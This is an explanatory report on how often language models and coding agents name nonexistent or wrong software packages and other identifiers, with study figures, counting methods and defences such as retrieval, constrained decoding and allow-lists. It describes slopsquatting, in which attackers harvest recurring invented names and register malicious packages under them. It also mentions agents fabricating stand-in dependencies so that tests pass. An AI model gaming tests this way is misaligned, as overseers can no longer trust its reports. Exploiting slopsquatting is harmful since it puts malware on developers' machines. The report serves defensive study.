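# How reliably AI models choose from very large sets of names and actions

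## What does it mean for a model to choose from a very large set?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, write text one small piece at a time. Most text still works if the wording changes slightly, as when a summary uses one word instead of a synonym. An identifier is a string that works only if it matches a record exactly, such as a package name, a tool name, a product number or a statute citation. A registry is the authoritative list of the identifiers that exist, and registries range from a few hundred entries to many millions.

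These choices now have practical consequences because models act as well as write. An agent is a model that works through other programs. It runs commands, installs software and calls tools, which are functions described to it by a name, a purpose and parameters. An agent's action space is the set of all actions it could take at a given step. Many of those actions contain an identifier, and often nobody reads it before the action takes effect.

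### One request, from prompt to installation

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to read the tables in a folder of PDF reports. The usual way to do this in Python, a widely used programming language, is with a package, which is code that someone else has published for reuse. One suitable package is Camelot, which turns each table in a PDF into a data structure ready for analysis. Camelot has separate names for installation and use, and they aren't interchangeable. According to the *Camelot* page on PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages, developers install it with `pip install camelot-py` and load it in their code with `import camelot`.

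The shorter name, *Camelot*, is also registered on PyPI, but that package is a framework for building desktop business applications and has nothing to do with PDFs. People mix the two up as well. On GitHub, a user who had installed both at different times reported that the `camelot` module had no `read_pdf` function, the one function the task needs.

The agent's command runs pip, the standard installer for Python. According to pip's *Broad functionality overview*, pip turns the package name into a requirement, fetches the index page for that name from PyPI, reads the links to the available files and downloads one of them. It then extracts the metadata, works out which other packages the first one needs, and installs them all, without checking at any step whether the package is what the developer wanted.

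Installing a bad package can do damage before any code uses it. If the package comes as source code, pip runs the package's build program with the user's permissions, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why Installing a Python Package Can Run Code*. The operators of PyPI, the package registry, describe it as "a repository for distributing packages, not a service for auditing them".

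### How a model writes a name

A model's vocabulary consists of tokens, which are short strings: whole words, parts of words, punctuation. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, given the prompt and everything written so far, and one token comes out. The probability of a whole name is the product of the steps:

P(name | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × P(token 3 | prompt, tokens 1–2) × …

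In an invented example for the PDF request, the model gives the token "camel" a probability of 0.50 after `pip install`, and then gives "ot" 0.98. Next, it gives "-py" 0.80, the end of the name 0.15, and some other ending that matches no package 0.05. Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives about 0.39 for `camelot-py`, 0.07 for `camelot`, the desktop framework, and 0.02 for a name that does not exist. The remaining half or so goes to other beginnings, some of which lead to other PDF libraries.

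The model assigns probabilities to real and nonexistent package names in the same way, using patterns learned in training, without looking the names up in PyPI. Length also matters, because the model can get any token wrong. If each token in a four-token name has a 0.99 probability of being correct, the whole name is correct about 96% of the time.

A model has very different information when it recalls a name than when it picks one from a list. Recall works well for names that appeared often in the training text. For a rare or recent name, the model may know what the thing does without knowing what its publisher called it. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Skills That Don't Exist*, found many such cases among skills, which are downloadable files of instructions that each teach an agent one task. The standard for these files dates from December 2025, after most of the models they tested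 had been trained. For a published skill named `monitoring-cpu-usage`, the model GLM-4.5 wrote `cpu-performance-monitor` on some runs and `cpu-performance-analyzer` on others. Both names describe the job well. Web search helped little, because searching for such a phrase returns many pages about the concept, which seem to confirm the name.

When the prompt lists the candidates, the model can read and compare them, then copy the spelling of the one it chooses. But the list has to include the right candidate, and the whole registry will rarely fit in the prompt. At roughly four tokens per name, the names on PyPI alone would take up more than three million tokens in every request. A list also strongly influences the model's choice without restricting it, so the model can still write a name that is not on the list.

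### Three ways to fall short

An **invented name** is an identifier that the model gives but the registry does not contain. In the PDF example, pip would find no files and stop with an error, and the developer would lose a few minutes. But if an attacker had anticipated the mistake and registered a malicious package under that name, pip would install it. Registering malicious packages under names that models tend to invent is known as slopsquatting.

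A **wrong-but-real choice** is an identifier that exists but is not the one the task called for, such as `camelot` in `pip install camelot`. An existence check, which looks the name up in the registry after the model has produced it, would not catch this error because the name is registered.

**No answer** means the model names nothing, whether or not a right option exists, and sometimes that is the correct response. Yuan and colleagues built their test to separate the two situations. Of their 15,000 prompts, 5,000 came from developer forums, where often no published skill fits the question, and 10,000 came from descriptions of real skills, so a right answer always existed. They also told the models to return an empty list when unsure.

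A hallucination rate, the share of names that are invented, measures only the first of these outcomes. In the same study, the coding agent Claude Code named no skill for 90.9% of prompts, which reduced the number of invented names, but 34.6% of the 234 distinct names it did produce were still invented. A model can also name a real skill that doesn't fit the prompt. Before the researchers added any defence, the best of four open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) named the right skill for 20.7% of the prompts that had one.

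### What the rate counts

Even for invented names alone, the rate depends on whether one counts responses, mentions or distinct names. In a hypothetical sample of 20 responses from a coding model, five name no package and the other 15 contain 40 package mentions. Because popular packages recur, those mentions cover only 10 distinct names. Two of the 10 are invented. One appears in three responses, and the other appears once, in one of the same three.

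| Unit | Invented | Total | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per mention | 4 mentions | 40 | 10% |
| Per response | 3 responses | 20 | 15% |
| Per distinct name | 2 names | 10 | 20% |

All three rates describe the same output. If the model declines 10 more requests, the per-response rate drops from 15% to 10% and the other two stay the same.

Error rates in real measurements also depend on what is counted. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave five models nearly 40,000 programming questions each and checked the packages they named against the live registries. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate of invented names per mention, 5.02%, but the lowest per response, 2.15%. It refused or returned no usable code for 31.5% of the questions. Counting repeated names also changes the total. Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned invented packages 1,098 times, using 605 distinct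 names.

The right unit depends on the question. A developer who wants to know how often a reply will contain a bad package needs the rate per response. The number of distinct invented names helps show how many an attacker could register, but a name that recurs a hundred times adds no more to that number than one that appears once. Comparing rates in different units can mislead. Yuan and colleagues compared their rates for skills, 6.5% to 62.0%, with the 5.2% to 21.7% that an earlier study by Spracklen and colleagues had reported for software packages, and attributed the difference to the models' ignorance of skills. That explanation is plausible, but some of the difference may come from the counting, because Yuan and colleagues counted distinct names, whereas the package figures, as Churilov notes, are based on mentions.

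### How large the sets are

The sets differ in size by a factor of many thousands. *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (Xu and Bouyarmane, 2026) gives figures for tool collections and for the codes that American hospitals and doctors use to record diagnoses. Unbound Medicine's *About ICD-10-CM Coding Guide* (2027) gives the newer total for the diagnosis codes.

| Set | Approximate size | Date | Source |
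|---|---|---|---|
| Tools available to one agent | 500 to 5,000 or more | August 2026 | Xu and Bouyarmane |
| US diagnosis codes (ICD-10-CM) | 74,719 | 2026 release | Xu and Bouyarmane |
| The same, current release | 74,879 | from October 1, 2026 | Unbound Medicine |
| Python packages on PyPI | 857,000 | July 2026 | Churilov |
| Agent skills on the index SkillsMP | over 1.7 million | mid-2026 | Yuan and colleagues |
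| JavaScript packages on npm | 4.2 million | July 2026 | Churilov |
| Products at a very large online retailer | tens of millions and more | order of magnitude only | |

These lists differ in how completely they record what exists. A government body issues the diagnosis codes on a fixed date, and a code is either in force or not. SkillsMP gathers its entries from public software repositories, so a skill can exist without being listed on SkillsMP. Yuan and colleagues therefore had to search GitHub as well before they could call a name invented.

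The lists also change. According to ACDIS's *ICD-10-CM code set for fiscal year 2027 released*, the 2027 diagnosis codes add 190 entries and delete 30. This net gain of 160 is the difference between the two totals in the table. A model trained on last year's codes can accurately reproduce a code that is no longer valid.

A correct format does little to ensure that a diagnosis code is real. These codes have three to seven characters: a letter, a digit, then letters or digits. Even leaving out codes that begin with U, about 15 billion seven-character strings fit this pattern, but there are fewer than 75,000 real codes of all lengths.

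### How small rates add up

An agent rarely makes just one choice. If each choice goes wrong with probability p, and the choices are independent, the chance of at least one error in n choices is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model makes an error in 4% of its choices, which is close to the rates per mention that Churilov measured for packages, a series of 20 choices will contain at least one error 56% of the time. With an error rate of 1%, this falls to 18%. Keeping it under 5% would require an error rate of about 0.25% per choice.

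Real errors cluster, so treating them as independent is a convenient simplification. Yuan and colleagues gave 500 prompts to seven models and agents, ten times each. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented a skill name for a prompt, it gave its most common invention 7.8 times out of ten on average, while the open-weight models gave theirs only 1.5 to 2 times. For a model like Claude Sonnet 4.6, an error depends largely on the request, and asking again will often produce the same wrong name.

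When errors cluster, fewer jobs contain one. In the extreme case, only 4% of jobs fail because those jobs get all 20 choices wrong and the rest get none wrong, although the average number of errors per job is still 0.8. Real work falls somewhere between 4% and 56%, so the 56% figure illustrates how small error rates compound and is not a forecast for any particular agent.

### Three ways to keep a model within real options

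**Retrieval grounding** means searching the registry first and giving the model the matching entries to choose from. Yuan and colleagues, for example, put the names of the ten skills closest in meaning to the request at the top of the prompt.

At each step of writing, **constrained decoding** blocks every token that cannot lead to a valid identifier and rescales the probabilities of the remaining tokens to sum to one. The software can find the valid continuations quickly with a trie, a tree that stores strings by their shared beginnings.

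An **allow-list** is a list of approved options that is enforced outside the model, so any option not on it is refused. pip's hash-checking mode is a strict version. It stops with an error if any dependency is missing from the developer's requirements file or is listed there without a fingerprint of its contents.

For the PDF request, a search for packages that read tables from PDFs should return `camelot-py` with its description, which gives the model a reason to prefer it to `camelot`, the desktop framework. Constrained decoding removes the nonexistent ending, which had a probability of 0.05, and divides that probability between the two real ones, so `camelot-py` rises from 0.80 to 0.84 and the wrong package, `camelot`, rises from 0.15 to 0.16. An allow-list that contains `camelot-py` but not `camelot` would block the wrong package, but it would also block every suitable library that nobody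 has approved yet.

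## How often do models name software packages that do not exist?

When recent models answer ordinary programming questions from memory, without searching a registry, between one in 28 and one in 20 of the package names they mention do not exist. Errors are far more common when the prompt already contains a false package name. There is much less evidence about agents that can look names up.

### The 2024 baseline

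*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) was the first large measurement of how often models name packages that do not exist. The study covered 16 models, three commercial ones from OpenAI and 13 open-weight ones. Half of the prompts were popular questions from Stack Overflow, a programming help site. The other half were coding tasks that a language model wrote from descriptions of the most downloaded packages. Fourteen models answered in both Python and JavaScript and two in Python only, which produced 576,000 code samples.

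The module that code loads can have a different name from its package, as with Camelot, so it is hard to tell from code alone which packages it needs. Only about 7% of the output contained an install command. The researchers therefore asked each model two questions about each sample: which packages its code required, and which packages would help with the original task. They compared every name with lists of PyPI and npm packages from January 10, 2024.

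The models named packages 2.23 million times, and in 440,445 cases (19.7%) the name was not on the lists. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-weight models. Rates for individual models and languages ranged from 3.59% for GPT-4 Turbo in Python to 35.71% for CodeLlama 7B in JavaScript. The models invented 205,474 distinct names.

Spracklen and colleagues found that neither memory of deleted packages nor small errors in real names explained most of the invented Python names. Of 12,871 packages deleted from PyPI, only 133 appeared among the invented names. Only 13.4% of the invented names were within two single-character changes of a real package name, and almost half were at least six changes away. Confusion between languages explained some of the names, since 8.7% were real JavaScript packages.

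### The same questions in 2026

In April 2026 Churilov put the same prompts to five newer models and collected 199,840 responses, one per prompt and model. In one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to set up monitoring for an application. Its code loaded `@opentelemetry/auto`, which does not exist, and on the next line `@opentelemetry/auto-instrumentations-node`, which does. (The prefix belongs to the OpenTelemetry project, so no outsider can register the missing name.)

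The last column of the table leaves out refusals and follows from the two columns before it.

| Model | Invented, per mention | Invented, per response | Refusals | Invented, per response with refusals left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% | 2.7% |
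| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% | 3.1% |

DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model in the group, names nonexistent packages about as often as the commercial models do. Churilov concludes that the gap between open and commercial models has closed among the most capable models. But DeepSeek V3.2 has 671 billion parameters, so its result is little evidence about the small open models that people run on their own computers, which made up most of the open models in the 2024 study.

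The lowest rate has barely changed in two years. Churilov compares Claude Haiku 4.5's 3.63% with GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59% in 2024, but the GPT-4 Turbo figure covers only Python. Including its JavaScript results raises it to about 3.8%. The two studies also collected names differently. Churilov took them from install commands and import statements in the responses, and found about 0.7 mentions per response. Spracklen and colleagues got almost four per sample because they asked the models to list packages. A model asked for a list may name packages it would never have used in code, so the two studies can't show precisely how much models have improved.

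The prompts have been public since January 2025, so some of the newer models may have seen them in training, which would also lower the rates.

The 2026 models invented package names more often on topics that had been popular in 2023 than on older ones. Invented names made up 3.10% of mentions on the 2023 topics and 2.28% on older topics for Stack Overflow questions, and 5.44% and 4.79% for the generated tasks. Spracklen and colleagues found the same pattern in 2024 and partly attributed it to the date at which each model's training data ended. Because the 2026 models learned from much later data, a likelier reason is that less text exists about newer packages.

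### Checking that a name is really missing

To count invented package names, a researcher has to confirm that each name was missing from the registry when the model wrote it. Churilov's first versions used package lists from 2025. The November 2026 version replaced them with checks against the live registries, and the rate of invented names fell by about a fifth for every model.

The new procedure begins by discarding strings that are not package names, such as file paths, placeholders and names that break the registry's rules. It then deals with import names, which can differ from package names. *Names Can Hurt* (2026), a test of coding models that run on a user's own machine, gives the example of Pillow, an imaging package that code imports as PIL. Such mismatches caused most of the mistakes in that test's checker. Churilov counted a Python name as correct if it appeared only in import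 statements and a public conversion table linked it to an existing package. If the name also appeared in an install command, Churilov still treated it as suspect, because pip would fetch whatever package had that exact name.

On November 7 and 8, Churilov looked up the remaining names in two rounds at least 12 hours apart, using two separate services for each registry. He counted a name as missing only if neither service found it in either round. If the services disagreed, he classed the name as unknown.

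For names that did exist, he compared the package's creation date with the time of the response. A package older than the response already existed when the model named it, even if it was missing from the 2025 list. If the package was newer, the model had invented the name and somebody had registered it afterwards, which a simple lookup in November would have missed.

For Claude Haiku 4.5, these steps reduced the invented mentions from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the 296 removed, 189 were import names of real packages, 51 were packages that existed when the model wrote the name, 44 were names that no registry would accept, 11 were reclassified as unknown, and one was a spelling variant.

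Some false alarms probably remain, since the conversion table covers only about 1,157 common import names. According to *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), earlier work overstated Python hallucination rates by up to 9.4 percentage points because it counted modules that come with Python as invented packages. Churilov checked his own candidates for this error and found no cases.

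### What refusals do to the two rates

Refusals lower the rate per response but not the rate per mention, which largely explains why GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest rate per response and the highest per mention. Churilov also counted an empty reply or a bare "none" as a refusal.

GPT-5.4-mini refused about 12,600 of its 39,969 prompts and named an invented package in about 860 of the remaining 27,400. Its rate of invented packages is 2.15% across all responses but 3.1% when refusals are excluded, which moves it from first place to third. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused almost a fifth of its prompts, and excluding those raises its rate from 2.75% to 3.4%.

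A refusal protects the developer from a bad package, so the lower figure fairly describes what users received, but it is a poor measure of how accurately the model recalls package names. The prompts that GPT-5.4-mini answered may have been easier or harder than the ones it refused. Churilov also ran this model at its minimal reasoning setting to save money, and did not test whether more reasoning would have changed either rate.

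### Names that come back

An attacker can exploit an invented name only if a model produces it again. Spracklen and colleagues tested this by taking 500 prompts that had led to an invented name and running each one ten more times. The model repeated the name all ten times in 43% of cases and never repeated it in 39%. Some of this consistency may come from a low temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. The researchers normally asked their package questions at a temperature of 0.01, at which a model gives nearly the same answer every time. Chat products usually run at higher temperatures, so their users may see more variation.

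In 2024, 81% of the distinct invented names came from only one model each. Churilov's five models also made many separate errors, but all five invented the same 104 names, 88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript. These were less than 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names but accounted for 42% of all mentions of invented names (2,699 of 6,363). Users are therefore most likely to encounter the names that every model invents.

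Churilov suggests two reasons for the overlap. First, tutorials and forum posts often refer to a package by its module name or a nickname, and every AI company trains on much the same public text. Second, models extend naming conventions too far. Four of the shared names begin with `@ember/`, the prefix of the JavaScript framework Ember. Code can load a module called `@ember/service`, but it is part of Ember's main package and can't be installed separately. Because the models learn these mistakes from the same material, a fix at one company would not remove them from other companies' models.

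This repetition makes slopsquatting practical. An attacker can ask one or more models many programming questions, collect the package names that no registry contains, and register the ones that recur most. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits the word "slopsquatting" to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation.

An attacker can register an invented name for free, and neither PyPI nor npm reviews a first upload. Churilov estimates that a survey on the scale of his own would cost about $1,160. A package registered under a name that all five models invent could reach customers of four AI companies, if the registry's rules allow an outsider to claim the name. Within six months, people had registered only about 1% of the invented names in Churilov's survey, and at least one of those packages contained malware.

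### When the question contains a false name

In the studies above, the user describes a task and the model chooses the packages. A user can also ask for a specific package that does not exist, perhaps after misremembering a name or copying it from another model's answer. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models on 270 impossible requests. Some asked for a mathematical impossibility, and others named a package or feature that had never existed. The right response was to point out the problem or offer a real alternative. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, judged the answers, and its judgments matched human labels on 94% of a sample of 138.

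When asked for help with a nonexistent npm package for loading an application's settings, 16 of the 17 models answered as if it existed. DeepSeek V3.2 supplied an install command, sample code, configuration options and a security tip. MiniMax-M3 had the lowest overall error rate in the study, but it attributed a different nonexistent package to Microsoft.

Across all 17 models, 94% of responses to requests for a nonexistent npm package with a well-formed name treated the package as real. For PyPI packages, the figure was 63%. The models caught misspellings much more often. When a request misspelled a real package's name, only 14% of responses used the wrong name.

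DeepSeek V3.2 appears in both studies, and its results differed greatly with the kind of question. (Churilov reached the model through an alias that DeepSeek can update, so the two studies may have tested different versions.) In answer to Churilov's open questions, it invented 4.8% of the package names it mentioned. When Dasu and colleagues asked it for nonexistent packages in the programming languages JavaScript and Rust, it accepted all 22. The first figure is a share of package mentions, while the second is a share of prompts designed to mislead. How often real prompts contain false names is unknown, so the benchmark can't give an error rate for everyday use.

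Larger models did better mainly on mathematical impossibilities, where errors fell from 84% for the smallest group of models to 32% for the largest. Errors on nonexistent packages and features fell only from 88% to 61%. A model can learn from many textbooks that an algorithm is impossible, but text rarely states that a package does not exist.

Ignorance is only part of the explanation. In 19% of the benchmark's errors, the model warned that the request might be impossible or that the thing might not exist, but wrote the code anyway. When Spracklen and colleagues asked four models whether each name in a mix of real and invented ones was a valid Python package, three were right more than 75% of the time, even about names they had invented themselves.

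Models could object more often without refusing many valid requests. Dasu and colleagues also wrote 91 requests that resembled the impossible ones but had a solution, and the models wrongly refused only once in 1,547 responses. The wording of a request also mattered, with errors 64% of the time when it asked for an example for internal documentation and 43% when the user claimed to be learning the language. Each request appeared in only one wording, so some of that gap may reflect the requests themselves. The study also left out the closed models that many developers use.

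### Newer models and agents that can look names up

Churilov's replication tested models released up to March 2026 and did not give them search tools. Published tests of agents with search tools are far smaller, and those described here also use models released before that date.

In *Slopsquatting*, a report from the security company Trend Micro, Park tested 11 models from the first half of 2025 or earlier on 100 web programming tasks. The tasks were deliberately difficult, each asking for the latest Python libraries in at least four specialised areas. Most answers contained no invented packages, but on some tasks a single model invented two to four. Park then manually ran the ten tasks with the most invented packages on coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The agents invented roughly half as many names.

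Cursor, a programming tool that Park had connected to live documentation and web search, did better still. Some of its remaining errors came from search results that described a JavaScript package, which the agent then requested in Python. The improvement is probably real but smaller than it looks, because Park chose tasks that had gone badly the first time, and some of them would have gone better on a second attempt even without new tools.

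A test with a direct lookup found a larger effect. In *I benchmarked 10 LLMs on slopsquatting*, Rubino tested ten models, including versions of Claude Opus and GPT-5.4, on 30 package names already known to be invented. Without a lookup, the models accepted between 0% and 87% of the names, with the highest rate coming from a small coding model running locally. With DepScope, a tool that checks whether a package exists, no model exceeded 3%, and only two of 299 attempts failed. Rubino published the results on DepScope's own website, and 30 names is a small sample. The prompts also supplied the false names, so the test shows that models usually accept a lookup's result, but it doesn't measure how often an agent would run a lookup on its own.

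Much of a coding agent's work doesn't involve adding a new package. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) found that agents added one in only 1.3% of their pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. That figure excludes anything an agent tried to install and then abandoned. Unlike a chatbot, an agent can also write a stand-in for a package it can't get. Matter (2026), in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, found that agents setting up a project usually did this so that the project's tests passed.

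## Does a larger registry make errors more common?

The rate of invented names does not consistently rise or fall with registry size. In the 2024 package study, models did worse with npm, the largest registry, than with PyPI, but in two later studies they did better with npm. A larger registry gives a model more names to remember, which should cause more errors. But it can also raise density, the share of plausible names that are registered, so a guess is more likely to match a package that exists. Higher density lowers the rate of invented names without improving the model's choices.

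### More names to remember

Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, studied how a system with limited memory can best tell real entries from a far larger number of plausible false ones. In their idealised case, no pattern separates the two groups, so the system can only memorise. If it has b bits of memory per real entry and its errors are scored by log loss, the usual measure in training, its best strategy is to accept all the real entries and a share 2⁻ᵇ of the false ones with the same confidence. Raising the confidence threshold doesn't help, because any threshold that rejects those false entries also rejects the real ones.

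The error rate therefore rises quickly as more names share the same memory. With 10 million bits for one million names, each name gets 10 bits, and the system accepts about 0.1% of false names. With two million names in the same memory, each name gets 5 bits, and the system accepts about 3% of false names.

Guo and Li tested the theory by fine-tuning a small language model, Qwen3.5-2B, on 10,000 real book numbers (ISBNs) and, separately, on random 13-digit numbers. In both cases the model stored only 14% to 22% more information than the theoretical minimum for the errors it made.

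Software packages differ from this case in ways that weaken the prediction. Package names follow conventions, so a model can infer some of them. The memory available for them also isn't fixed, since a model trained on more JavaScript can devote more of its capacity to JavaScript packages. And a million obscure packages add little to what a model needs to remember if requests rarely call for them.

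### Guesses that happen to exist

In a hypothetical example, a model recalls the right name for 90% of requests and guesses a plausible name for the other 10%. Apart from the rare lucky guess, density determines how many of those guesses are names that don't exist and how many are real names that are wrong for the request.

| Right name recalled | Density | Invented names | Wrong-but-real choices | Share of errors a lookup catches |
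|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.2 | 8% | 2% | 80% |
| 90% | 0.7 | 3% | 7% | 30% |
| 85% | 0.7 | 4.5% | 10.5% | 30% |

The hallucination rate falls from 8% in the first row to 3% in the second, although the model is wrong just as often, so a lookup in the registry catches far fewer of the errors. The registry in the last row is also harder to remember, and recall drops to 85%. Total errors are 50% higher than in the first row, but the hallucination rate is much lower, at 4.5%. Counting only invented names would therefore make this registry look safer than the one in the first row.

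The density of a real registry is hard to state as a single number because it depends on the kind of name. Short, ordinary words are often taken. The developer Tim Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting: checking that the package exists is not a defence*, describes a script that searched his coding agents' logs for install commands. It also mistakenly picked up "installation", "both" and "binaries" from ordinary sentences, and all three were registered package names. Far more combinations are free among long names made of several words.

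### What comparisons between languages found

Each programming language has its own main registry, so researchers can compare registries by asking the same models for code in different languages. Krishna and colleagues did this in *Importing Phantoms* (January 2025) with 11 models and three registries: npm for JavaScript (3.39 million names), PyPI for Python (605,000) and crates.io for Rust (170,000). The mean hallucination rate was lowest for the largest registry, npm, at about 15%, and highest for the smallest, crates.io, at about 25%.

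Spracklen and colleagues compared the two larger registries and found that their models invented more names in JavaScript than in Python, which they attributed to npm's larger and more fragmented set of names. But when Churilov put the same questions to five newer models in 2026, all five invented names more often in Python. The gap in the rate per mention ranged from 2.3 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 3.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

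*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (August 2026) tested eight small open-weight models and added Ruby, another language with a relatively small registry. Five models had their highest hallucination rate in Rust and three in Ruby. Rates in Python and JavaScript were close. JavaScript's was higher for four models, Python's was higher for three, and the two were tied for one.

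| Study | Models | Hallucination rates by language |
|---|---|---|
| Spracklen and colleagues, 2024 | 14 tested in both languages | JavaScript higher than Python |
| Krishna and colleagues, 2025 | 11 | JavaScript about 15%, Rust about 25%, Python in between |
| Churilov, 2026 | 5 recent, mostly commercial | JavaScript 1.7–2.9%, Python 4.4–6.0%, per mention |
| *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses*, 2026 | 8 small, open-weight | Python 22%, JavaScript 23%, Ruby 35%, Rust 38%, mean of the models' rates per mention |

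The size of npm cannot explain both the 2024 result and its reversal, because npm had more than five times as many names as PyPI in the figures Krishna and colleagues used and still had about five times as many in July 2026. Churilov suggests that newer models have learned npm's simpler naming conventions better than Python's, which mix several styles and often give a package one name for installation and another for use.

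### Why the comparisons cannot isolate size

Three or four registries are too few to separate the effect of size from that of other differences between languages. Three registries can be ranked in six ways, so even if size had no effect, the order that Krishna and colleagues found would occur by chance one time in six. Far more public code exists in JavaScript and Python than in Rust, so models see their common packages more often in training. That alone could produce higher error rates in Rust, whatever the size of its registry.

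Code in some languages also needs more packages than code in others. In Churilov's data, Python responses were five to nine times as likely as JavaScript responses to contain an invented package, partly because JavaScript responses named fewer packages. The gap per package mention was much smaller. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the published rates imply about twice as many package mentions in Python as in JavaScript.

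The way researchers count errors can also favour one language. Python still came out worse after Churilov removed the common import names, but its figures include the rarer ones, which have no real counterpart in JavaScript. Counting standard library modules, which come with the language, as invented packages also distorts the comparison. In the August 2026 test, this would have added 7.6 percentage points to the Python rate under ordinary settings but only 2.2 to the Ruby rate.

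Such effects can be large in Rust. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (Zheng, Guan and Liu, 2026) found that 22% of the crates (Rust packages) mentioned by six models did not exist. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate, 16%, compared with its rates of 5.6% for Python and 2.7% for JavaScript in Churilov's study. But 45% of the names counted as nonexistent crates were parts of Rust's standard library or of other crates, which the study had treated as separate packages. The most frequent was `thread`, a standard library module.

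Some of the remaining names may not be package names either. The study treated text before a double colon as a possible crate, but data types also appear there in Rust code. Names on its list such as `httpresponse` and `myenum` look like types called `HttpResponse` and `MyEnum`. If the count includes many of these, that could help explain why the rate barely changed with model size, from 20.4% for a Qwen2.5-Coder model with 0.5 billion parameters to 20.1% for one with 32 billion. In the August 2026 test, by contrast, the Rust rate was 40% for the smaller Gemma model and 19% for the larger one.

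The order of languages can even reverse within one study. When the August 2026 researchers put a nonexistent package name into each request, Rust went from having the highest average rate of invented packages to having the lowest rate for each of the eight models. They credit Rust's strict naming conventions. Judging by the raw counts, part of the change may have a simpler cause, since the models named more real packages in their Rust answers. Mistral-7B mentioned invented packages more often in Rust (1,361 times) than in JavaScript (992 times), but they were a smaller share of its package mentions in Rust (47% against 66%) because it also named many more real packages.

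### Near neighbours in a registry

As a registry grows, more wrong guesses match the names of real packages, as `camelot` does when the intended package is `camelot-py`. Another PDF table reader, `tabula-py`, has the same problem. Code imports it as `tabula`, but when Schipper checked PyPI in September 2026, `pip install tabula` installed an unrelated tool for formatting plain-text tables, last updated in 2012.

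*Names Can Hurt* suggests that such cases are common. Its detector flagged 179 package mentions as suspicious, and about half of the names were already on PyPI, including `tabula` and `faiss`, which has a similar name to the search library `faiss-cpu`. The models did not necessarily choose the wrong package in all of these cases, because the detector read import statements as well as install commands, and `import tabula` is correct code for someone who has installed `tabula-py`.

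Many invented names are also very close to real ones. Of the 104 names that all five of Churilov's models invented, 54 differ from a registered package's name by one added, removed or changed character. Those 54 account for 1,571 of the 2,699 mentions of shared invented names. Forty-nine of them are Python (PyPI) names and five are npm names.

Closeness to a real name is weak evidence on its own that a model misspelled that name. An eight-character name has about 620 one-edit variants, using letters, digits and hyphens, and it counts as close if even one of them is registered. With two edits there are nearly 200,000 variants. Churilov found that 81 of the 104 names were within two edits of a registered name, so he rejected the two-edit test as uninformative. The same caution applies to Rust, where Zheng and colleagues found that 41% of invented crate mentions were within two edits of a real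 crate, after excluding misused modules.

Registering a name can change the type of error even when the model's output stays the same. People have since registered a few of the invented names in Churilov's survey. If a model repeats one of these, a lookup will find it, and the mistake counts as choosing the wrong real name rather than inventing one.

### What the theoretical bound says about size

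Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved a lower limit on errors that ties a model's ability to write valid answers to its ability to recognise them:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V| / |E| − δ

The terms have the following meanings, here with "valid" taken to mean that a package name is registered:

- The error rate is the probability that the model writes an invalid answer, in this case an invented name.
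- |V| is the number of valid names and |E| the number of plausible names that are invalid.
- The misclassification rate comes from a test in which half the names are valid ones, drawn as often as they occur in the training data, and half are invalid ones drawn at random. The model counts as judging a name valid if it would write that name with a probability above 1/|E|.
- δ measures calibration at that cutoff. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to names above the cutoff and the share of the training data that those names make up.

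The proof uses the cutoff of 1/|E|, above which a name is judged valid. If the model misjudges 4% of the invalid names as valid, each of them has a probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up at least 4% of what it writes. Suppose it also misjudges valid names that make up 6% of the training data. A well-calibrated model must then give about 6% of its probability to names at or below the cutoff. Valid names can account for at most |V|/|E| of this, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of no more than 1/|E|. The rest goes to invalid names. In total, invalid names make up at least 10% of what the model writes, minus |V|/|E| and any error in calibration. The 10% is twice the misclassification rate of 5%.

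If 1% of plausible names are registered, the ratio of registered to unregistered names, |V|/|E|, is about 0.01, and a well-calibrated model with a 5% misclassification rate must invent at least 9% of the names it writes. If 20% are registered, the ratio is 0.25, and this lower bound is informative only when the misclassification rate exceeds 12.5%. If 70% are registered, the ratio is 2.3, and the bound is below zero at any misclassification rate.

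As in the example with 90% recall, a denser registry changes how many errors count as inventions but not the total number of errors, so a weaker bound does not mean that the model makes fewer mistakes. If a valid answer must be the right package for the request, |V| shrinks to one or a few names and every real but wrong package moves into |E|, which brings the ratio close to zero however full the registry is.

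The formula also does not predict that a larger registry causes more errors. The number of names enters only through |V|/|E| and the misclassification rate, and the theorem does not specify how that rate changes as a registry grows. The theorem applies to base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system can avoid such errors by answering from a fixed database and otherwise saying that it doesn't know.

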